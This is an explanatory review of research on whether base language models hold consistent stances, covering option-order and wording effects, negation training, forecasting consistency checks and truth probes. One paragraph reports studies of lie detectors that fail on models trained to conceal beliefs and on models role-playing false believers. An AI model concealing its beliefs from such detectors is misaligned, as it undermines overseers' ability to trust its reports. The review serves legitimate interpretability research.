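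Reversing the options doesn't reverse the effect of wording. Averaging reduces that effect only if the researcher adds wordings that bias the answer in different directions. If all the wordings are affirmative and the model tends to answer "yes", they all bias the answer the same way. The average then becomes very stable, and similar prompts would reproduce it, but it may measure only that tendency.

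Here are the log-odds of "agree" for three invented models, with two wordings in both orders:

| | Wording 1, "agree" first | Wording 1, "agree" second | Wording 2, "agree" first | Wording 2, "agree" second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

Model 2 has a strong order bias, but both wordings give the same mild preference of 0.5. Model 3 has no order bias, but its preference reverses with the wording. Its average therefore depends on which wordings the researcher happened to write, and a third wording that scored like the first would raise it to 1.5. Models 2 and 3 have the same average and the same spread, so the difference between them shows only in the individual scores.

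Even order effects are harder to remove when there are more than two options. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models, apparently post-trained, on 1,200 four-option questions. They rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter, then averaged the probabilities.

One question was about what would be most useful at home during a power failure. A compressed-weight copy of the smaller model answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, whatever "A" stood for. Averaging over the rotations cancelled this preference for "A" and left a weaker signal from the content. "Flashlights and extra batteries" then had the highest probability, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

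Letter preference explained only part of the inconsistency across all the questions. When Khan and colleagues reversed the list and repeated the rotations, the averaged answer changed on 19% of the questions for the smaller uncompressed model and 15% for the larger one. Without averaging, the pairwise flip rates were 42% and 28%. Rotation gives each option every letter but mostly preserves which option follows which, so effects of that sequence can remain after averaging.

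Averaging also can't help when a model's outputs carry no information about the right answer. After the researchers added strong random noise to the smaller model's weights, its averaged answers were right 26% of the time, about what guessing would give. The four answer letters together got only 4.5% of the next-token probability.

### Fewer flips or a weaker lean?

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain why two remedies can seem equally good and still do different things. They tested 41 base and post-trained models on 12 benchmarks. A common bias score measures how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, using the standard deviation of the letters' shares. If each option appears equally often under every letter, this score is exactly

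$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate over items} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only from the questions whose answer changes. Questions with a stable answer contribute equally to every letter, so they add no skew. A model that changes 60% of its answers with a skew of 0.05 and a model that changes 10% with a skew of 0.30 both get a score of 0.03.

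One remedy, called prior correction, divides each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter. It mainly reduced the skew and left almost all the flips. Combining the probabilities from an order and its reversal removed about a third of the flips. But Ok and colleagues found that some questions stopped flipping because the model chose the same wrong option every time. They recommend reporting accuracy alongside both factors, which isn't possible for opinion questions because they have no correct answer.

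Averaging a model's answers to a yes/no question over both option orders guarantees that the result won't change when the options are swapped, just as Imel and Qi's repair guarantees that the probabilities add up to one. A perfect consistency score after averaging is therefore not evidence that the model has a stance.

A study that averages a base model's opinions should report four things:

1. The answer mass for each version.
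2. The score for each version, with its wording and option order, so that readers can separate a letter bias from a disagreement between wordings.
3. The spread across versions, preferably in log-odds.
4. The average itself, with the rule for combining the versions.

### How many orders does an audit need?

A yes/no question has only two option orders, so testing both finds every answer that depends on order. Longer lists require testing more orders. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, measured how many random orders it takes to detect a question whose answer depends on order. They tested Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters that scores listed options instead of generating text and is neither a base model nor an assistant. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer to 25.8% of 951 questions.

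| Options | Orders in the full test | Unstable items found with two orders | With four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | – |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

Testing only two option orders misses many unstable items because an unstable answer need not change with every reordering. If five of six orders give one answer and the sixth gives another, only a third of the possible pairs of orders include the sixth.

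The figures for 12 options are probably too optimistic, since the full test used only six of the 479 million possible orders. When Khan and L tried 24 orders on the same 270 questions, the share of unstable items rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Two orders would find only a little more than a third of the items that were unstable across those 24.

A researcher can test both orders of "yes" and "no" but not every possible paraphrase, so a model's judgments could vary little across four wordings and still change on a fifth.

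### Training models to respond to "not"

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to repair negation in the pretrained model BERT. Their program turned Wikipedia sentences into negated ones and showed BERT both versions together, such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational", with the last word missing. Training then penalised the probability p of the original word, "soul":

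$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(1 - p)$$

The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The original sentence must be included because many Wikipedia sentences can't be judged true or false on their own. A second term kept BERT's predictions for sentences without a negation close to what they had been.

On Kassner and Schütze's negated facts, BERT's top prediction was the ruled-out word in 4% of cases, down from 9%, averaged over four groups of facts. Accuracy on the original facts stayed about the same. For the prompt "iOS is not developed by", the top prediction changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft".

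Rezaei and Blanco (2025) point out in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* that a low error on this test proves little. A model that produced random words after every "not" would almost never name the ruled-out word. A better test is whether the training helps with new tasks. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on negated pairs rose from 65% to 74% on a small dataset, but by less than two percentage points on two large ones. They suspect that the extensive fine-tuning on the large datasets made BERT forget what it had learned about negation.

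Rezaei and Blanco instead trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise which sentence fits a context. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the right continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the wrong one is "It displayed some images". The program both added and removed negations, so the models couldn't succeed by always choosing the sentence with "not".

They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about short passages and counted how often a model was right about a passage and all three of its edited versions. One edit paraphrases the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. The smaller RoBERTa improved from 2.4% to 17.6%, and the larger one from 29.6% to 34.0%. The smaller BERT only went from 3.4% to 3.6%, although its accuracy on single passages rose by more than two percentage points, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more consistent answers.

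### One repair can leave other contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested whether a prompt meant to reduce inconsistency under negation also reduces it under paraphrase. It used the post-trained models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The prompt told them to write the opposite of each question and answer both together, so that they would consider the same pair whichever of the two questions they were asked.

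The table shows how often two forecasts that should have agreed differed by more than 0.2, after allowing for the negation:

| | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% |

Consistency under negation improved in both models, but consistency under paraphrase got worse. GPT-4's paraphrase result went from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, which could be chance, but the benefit clearly didn't carry over from negation to paraphrase. A separate prompt that told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering didn't clearly improve consistency under paraphrase either.

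A follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), found the same limit using a more systematic correction. If a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, someone could bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happens. The paper's program asks a post-trained model several related questions and adjusts the answers until no such bet is possible. For a statement and its negation, the statement's adjusted log-odds equal the stance part, which is half the difference between the two original log-odds.

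The program made forecasts more consistent only on the checks it used, and it didn't make them more accurate. Yet among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, so consistency can indicate accuracy without causing it.

Both repairs also depend on a model that follows instructions. A researcher who reads a base model's next-token probabilities could apply the adjustment to the results, but couldn't simply tell the model to consider the opposite question first.

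### Making option order irrelevant

For option order, Liu and colleagues compared eight remedies on a decision model that they had fine-tuned from the base model Qwen3 1.7B. They measured average accuracy across orders, then subtracted the share of questions that the model got right in every order tested. This difference is the worst-case loss. The table gives averages over seven datasets, in percent and percentage points:

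| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Prior correction | 67.9 | 12.5 |
| New option orders in a second round of training | 68.6 | 9.8 |
| Averaging 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 |
| Averaging 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0.0 |

Prior correction probably failed because most of the order effects differed from question to question, so one correction per position couldn't remove them. With tree attention, each option's tokens can attend to the question but not to the other options, and every option starts at the same position number, so the model has no information about which option came first.

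Fine-tuning with shuffled options helped Laya more. Khan and L cut its flip rate over items from 25.8% to 7.2% this way. Fine-tuning on the same examples without shuffling cut it to 11.4%, so most of the gain came from learning the task. The benefit of shuffling looks even smaller across repeated training runs, where the flip rate averaged 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without.

The fine-tuned model also still had a position bias after the shuffled training, though it was mostly hidden on ordinary questions. When all 12 options had the same description, the model gave the most likely position 2.2 times the probability of the least likely. Such a bias would matter most on a questionnaire where the model has no strong preference.

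### What does the trained model's answer represent?

Training for consistency alone doesn't specify which answer the model should give. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in one wording and 0.3 in another. A penalty on the difference falls to zero whether both become 0.55, 0.9 or 0.1. Only other parts of the training can favour one of these outcomes.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model trained to give matching answers to paraphrased questions about medical images learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers had to add a training term that rewarded correct answers, much as Elazar and colleagues needed BERT's ordinary training objective to preserve the model's factual knowledge. Nobody can supply correct answers about the ethics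 of eating meat, so the training examples would have to contain somebody's opinions, or the model would settle on an answer for reasons unrelated to its original view.

Training can greatly change consistency even without a consistency penalty. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The base Qwen3 4B solved all three paraphrases of 26% of the problems, and the final post-trained version did so for 84%. Part of this increase reflects greater ability, since the share of problems solved in at least one wording also rose, from 53% to 89%. But of the problems solved in at least one wording, the share failed in another fell from 51% to 6%. The post-trained model's consistency is therefore poor evidence of how consistent its base model was.

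A trained model may also answer consistently because it has gained an ability the base model lacked. The fine-tuning that fixed OLMo 2's handling of negation changed how the model encodes the statement itself, so its new answers didn't simply reveal judgments the base model already held.

Some of this training can happen while a model is still a base model. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining so that their models would know the format. All four models got the same questions, so the comparison between them is fair. But the model trained on ordinary text, which scored 45%, had practised answering with a letter, and a model trained only on web pages might have scored differently.

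## Does inconsistency show that there is no stance to measure?

Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 when asked whether eating meat is wrong, and 0.75 when asked whether it is not wrong. These probabilities add up to 1.20, so they can't both reflect the same coherent view. But three very different kinds of model could produce these numbers, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show that the model has no view.

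### Three explanations of the same numbers

The model may have no stance. Its answers have log-odds of −0.20 and 1.10, which gives a stance part of −0.65, a lean towards accepting meat. If it has no stance, this lean is an accident of the wording. Other wordings would then lean the other way about as often, and the average over many wordings and both option orders would be near zero.

Or the model may have a stance that its answers reflect poorly. In that case, the lean of −0.65 is real, and a bias toward "yes" adds 0.45 to the log-odds of "yes" in both answers. Other wordings might strengthen or weaken the bias, but the lean would stay close to −0.65. A probe might also find the lean in the model's internal states even though the raw answers conflict.

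Or the model may reproduce the views of many authors. People with all sorts of opinions wrote the pretraining text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of whoever probably wrote the text so far, including their beliefs and goals, and that these representations then influence how the text continues. As a formula, with a running over the possible kinds of author:

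$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{yes} \mid a, \text{text})$$

Suppose some authors think eating meat is wrong, the others don't, and each of them answers consistently. If the model gave the same probability, 0.35, that the author is a critic of meat after "Eating meat is wrong" and after "Eating meat is not wrong", its probabilities of "yes" would be 0.35 and 0.65, which add up to one. But the wording is itself evidence about who is writing. If the first prompt raises the probability of a critic to 0.45 and the second lowers it to 0.25, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.45 and 0.75. These add up to 1.20, although every author is consistent.

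*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot never commits to one. It only makes each answer fit the earlier ones, which gradually narrows the set of possible objects. The paper suggests that a chatbot likewise maintains a set of possible characters that the conversation narrows down, though it needn't represent any of them explicitly. The idea should apply at least as well to base models, which haven't been trained to play one particular character.

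If this is right, contradictions should be more common between separate prompts than within one text, because each new prompt starts again with the full set of characters. Having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question and its opposite in the same prompt did reduce contradictions under negation. But those are post-trained models following an instruction, so this is weak evidence about base models.

The three explanations make different predictions:

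| Explanation | Average over wordings and orders | Stance part in different wordings | Effect of a cue about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stance | Close to even | Agrees no more than by chance | None in particular |
| Stance shown badly | Leans one way | Stays similar | Little effect on the underlying stance |
| Many authors | Often intermediate | Stays similar | Moves towards that author's view |

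If a model's answers change with a cue about the author, that change alone can't show whether the model has a stance, because a model with a firm stance could still imitate somebody else. The change is more informative if the model also gives stable, intermediate answers without the cue.

### Could a contradictory model have beliefs at all?

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what somebody else believes. Both thought that the interpreter must find a good deal of coherence before attributing any beliefs. In Davidson's view, something that fits with nothing else the person thinks isn't a belief. The interpreter must also be charitable, which for Davidson means assuming that the person is right about most things. Lewis thought the interpreter should even attribute mistakes to the person, if we would have made them with the same evidence and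 training.

On this view, a base model that said "yes" to everything would have no beliefs, rather than contradictory ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt a milder form of the view to language models, in which coherence comes in degrees. People contradict themselves too, and we still find it useful to say that they believe things. One pair of answers that adds up to 1.20 therefore tells us very little about whether a model has a stance.

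Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find a model's stable beliefs from its behaviour alone. A researcher can't pay a model for honest forecasts, as economists do with people, but can inspect every number inside it. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which should meet four standards:

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
2. Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, gives the same result for sentences with the same meaning, and also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
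3. Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Coherence is necessary for identifying a belief, but far from sufficient. A representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, and it would then pass the tests of negation, paraphrase and option order. This is a problem for questions of value, because a base model could represent what most people think about eating meat without having a stance of its own.

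Accuracy helps to distinguish a representation of truth from one of common opinion, at least where most people are wrong. But testing accuracy requires settled answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims like "humans have free will", and moral claims have the same problem. If a representation worked uniformly across many factual subjects, researchers would have some reason to trust it on contested ones. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, even about the same cities, which so far is weak evidence against uniformity.

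### Is a base model supposed to be consistent?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question whether a base model does anything wrong when it contradicts itself. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because people ought to be coherent, whereas that requirement doesn't apply to a toaster, which is arational.

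They argue that most base models, like a toaster, have no beliefs. A false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake. A base model's internal states serve to predict text. Even if they represent the world, a false representation that improves the predictions serves its purpose, so it isn't a belief. The training text also contradicts itself, and a model that learns it well may have to reproduce the contradictions. If the text is incoherent enough, a model can assign a probability above 50% to both a claim and its negation and still predict the text well.

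Hofweber and colleagues make exceptions for models post-trained to be truthful and for base models pretrained on text selected for being true. Once truth is the aim, the need for coherence follows from a result by the philosopher James Joyce. For any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. In the example about meat, lowering both probabilities by 0.10 gives 0.35 and 0.65. Assuming the statement is either true or false, this reduces the total squared error by 0.02 in both cases.

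They also propose a definition of how strongly a model believes a claim p. Let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that agree after the question "Is it the case that p?", such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) the total for replies that disagree. Then

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

With only "yes" and "no" on the lists, this "credence" is the answer probability. The definition deliberately doesn't require agreement with not-p to equal disagreement with p, so a model that contradicts itself still has a well-defined strength of belief in both p and not-p. But the definition relies on one form of question, so it doesn't show whether a lean would persist under a different wording, and a model can have a "credence" in this sense without having a stance.

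Herrmann and Levinstein reject the related argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They argue that what a process selects for doesn't determine how the result works. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a base model may represent the world and deny only that the purpose of its states is to be true. The dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem. A researcher who wants to know whether a base model leans towards a claim needs a lean that persists, whether or not the model is obliged to have one.

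The argument does give the many-authors explanation some support, because it predicts that contradictions in the training text lead to contradictions in the answers. Hofweber and colleagues report early results from models pretrained on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The models' probabilities appeared to vary with that amount.

### Searching for beliefs that add up to one

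Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to search for beliefs inside a model. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs a set of yes/no questions but no correct answers:

1. Write each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal state at the end of each text.
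3. Subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻.

Training minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, the same calculation as Imel and Qi's repair.

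Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. GPT-J, a base model, answered correctly 53.2% of the time, or 56.0% after a correction for favouring one answer. The consistency probe was right 61.7% of the time, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompts. We would expect this if GPT-J's answers were a poor guide to its knowledge. But a probe trained on the correct answers reached 78.1%, so the consistency probe missed much of the available information.

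The method also doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves the training score unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Accuracy can't be measured for claims about the ethics of eating meat, so a researcher could find a perfectly consistent division of moral claims and still not know which half the model treats as true. Burns and colleagues describe a possible solution that uses statements joined by "and", but they didn't use it in their evaluations.

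### When the probe finds something else

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method on the base model LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations. The probes met the training objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score was 50%, because each probe was scored using whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. For the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not", even though the subtraction in step 3 was meant to prevent this.

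They argue that a better subtraction wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Take any property of a statement x, such as being commonly believed, and call it C. The laws of probability guarantee that

$$P(x \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not-}x \text{ or not-}C) = 1$$

"True and commonly believed" therefore meets the requirement as well as "true" does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that for any feature h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, there is a probe that makes both terms of the training objective exactly zero. That probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

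The proof shows that such probes would get a perfect score, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on several models, including the base model Chinchilla 70B. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. Many of the probes then separated the prompts perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance.

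A more realistic version added a character, Alice, who thinks the review is positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her answer to each question. On the topic that her attitude affected, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

This is some evidence for the many-authors explanation, since the internal states of a base model evidently contained a character's opinion. They still contained the sentiment of the review too. When the researchers plotted the states from the version that stated Alice's opinion, the largest division was by her opinion, and positive and negative reviews formed smaller groups within it. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion unusually useful for predicting the next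 word.

Training a probe on correct answers avoids some of these problems but has others. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on LLaMA 30B. In the last layer, the probes were 83% accurate on scientific facts but 41% accurate on their negations. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to 53%, or 60% in the best layer tested. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three of the last nine layers, but Burns and colleagues sometimes got their best results from the middle of a network. The low accuracy on negations shows that these probes hadn't isolated truth, but LLaMA may still represent it elsewhere.

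Even a perfect probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Laubrock's probes could be doing something similar. They separated true from false negated statements perfectly in Apertus, whose own answers were mostly reversed. To show that the model has a stance that its answers distort, a researcher would also have to change the internal states that the probe reads and check whether the output changes as expected.

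Newer probes haven't solved this. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal a belief that they revealed in their written reasoning. The detectors that used internal states or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight probes it tested became unreliable. The models in both studies were presumably post-trained, but base models take on characters from their context just as readily, so a probe's result on one prompt is weak evidence of a view the model holds in general.

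### How well does a belief hold up among others?

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures whether a model's belief persists when it is combined with other claims that the model doesn't reject. A model may assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

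To measure this, they use a probe from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, which classifies statements as true, false or neither. Statements in the "true" class count as the model's beliefs, and those in the "true" and "neither" classes make up the set X of claims that it doesn't reject. The stability of a belief P is

$$\gamma(P) = \text{share of the other claims } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } P(P \mid x) > t$$

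where t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the model's beliefs. To estimate P(P | x), the researchers give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and apply a similar probe to its internal state. A stability of 0.88 means that the belief stays above the threshold for 88% of the other claims.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for claims about city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability a model assigned to a claim on its own typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. Model size had no consistent effect.

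They then checked whether less stable beliefs change more easily when challenged. They paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effect was small. The median difference was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a probability scale, depending on the subject, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

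The appendix repeats the analysis with the 12 matching base models. Stability was again generally highest for claims about cities, and the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile across base models. But the base models differed more from each other than the post-trained models did, and the link between stability and resistance to challenge was weaker, with most effects close to zero. Dies and colleagues suggest this may be because the challenge is a conversation, which base models had to process as a plain transcript. On beliefs that both versions of a model shared, the post-trained version was more stable in 28 of 36 comparisons.

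These results suggest that base models organise factual claims in a regular way before any post-training. The evidence is indirect, because a probe trained on correct answers defines what counts as a belief. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the similarities between post-trained models could also come from the statements or the method, and the same applies to base models. In an alternative version of their measure, replacing "x and P" with "P and x" changed the estimated probabilities, so order effects appear in internal states as well as in the choice between "A" and "B".

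### Testing the explanations on facts

Several base models score near-perfectly on Laubrock's true/false test, so the lack of a stance cannot be the general explanation for inconsistency on questions of fact. That explanation remains plausible for facts a model has never learned.

Some of the contradictions are best explained by the model having a stance that its answers reflect poorly. This explanation fits the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, where subtracting a constant bias was enough to make most answers correct. It fits OLMo 2 less well, because fine-tuning had to change how that model encoded negated statements.

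The many-authors explanation matters most when the context suggests an author who gets facts wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Most of their models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The consistency probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so the context had changed UnifiedQA's answers without removing the information inside the model.

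A base model can also reason correctly and still contradict itself. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat a belief as a consistent pattern of answers, regardless of internal states. They checked whether a model that accepts "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepts "Blackbirds have wings". The base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B were equally accurate and coherent, so post-training isn't always what makes a model's answers coherent.

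### Testing the explanations on values

The "no stance" explanation is more plausible for questions of value. It fits the nearly even poll answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in large base models, and perhaps Moore and colleagues' results too. But it doesn't hold for every issue, since the base version of OLMo 3 had statistically significant positions on six of Ceron and colleagues' eight policy issues. A habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain these positions, because its effect would largely cancel out across the study's negated and inverted statements.

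A nearly even average can also hide a stance that is weak but perfectly reproducible. Suppose a model's stance parts differ between claims with a standard deviation of s, and the choice of wording adds random variation with a standard deviation of w. The correlation between two wordings, calculated over many claims, is then

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + w^2}$$

If s is 0.2, most of the probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the answers seem to show almost no preference for "yes" or "no". The correlation is still 0.80 if w is 0.1, but it falls to 0.04 if w is 1. A model without any stance would have a correlation of zero. The correlation is therefore a better test than the average, provided the wordings don't share a bias, such as a lower probability of "yes" for any sentence containing "not".

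The spread of a total score is no substitute for this comparison. Ward and colleagues sampled 100 yes/no questions about LGBTQ people, such as whether only men and women should have sexual relations with each other, and repeated this 100 times. They found that the share of hostile answers varied less for the post-trained GPT-4 than for GPT-3, which may have been a base or a post-trained version. But if each round draws its questions independently, a share p has a standard deviation of

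$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

This variation is 5 percentage points if half the answers are hostile and about 2 points if 5% are. It is the same whether the model answers each question identically every time or at random. GPT-4 also had the lowest share of hostile answers, which alone would make its scores vary less.

It is hard to test whether a base model has moral views that its answers express poorly. Probes trained on correct answers need an answer key, which moral questions lack, and contrast-consistent search might find the majority opinion or some other prominent feature instead. If part of the model's stance stayed stable across versions of a question, that would support the hidden-views explanation and the many-authors explanation equally.

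The evidence that base models reproduce the views of the many people who wrote their training text is mixed. OLMo 3's positions closely match its main training corpus, as one would expect if it reproduced those views. The census question about giving birth counts against a simple version of the idea. A model that reproduced what people say about themselves should strongly favour "No", but the base models' averaged answers were nearly even. Either the models weren't reproducing people's answers, or the lettered options obscured the fact that they were.

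An experiment on a base model could separate the explanations better. Researchers would give the model a few hundred contested claims, each in several wordings, with and without negation and in both option orders, and calculate the correlation between wordings. They would then present the same prompts as extracts from identifiable sources, such as a vegetarian magazine or a cattle farmers' newsletter. If the part of the answers that reflects stance agrees across wordings and moves towards the views of whichever source the prompt names, the model is probably reproducing the views of many authors.

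A value of 0.35 for "Eating meat is wrong" would then be a meaningful measurement if it stayed the same across changes of wording and format. It would describe how the model distributes opinions among the people who might have written the text. A researcher studying the influence of pretraining data may want that number, but it would be a mistake to read it as the model's own opinion about meat.
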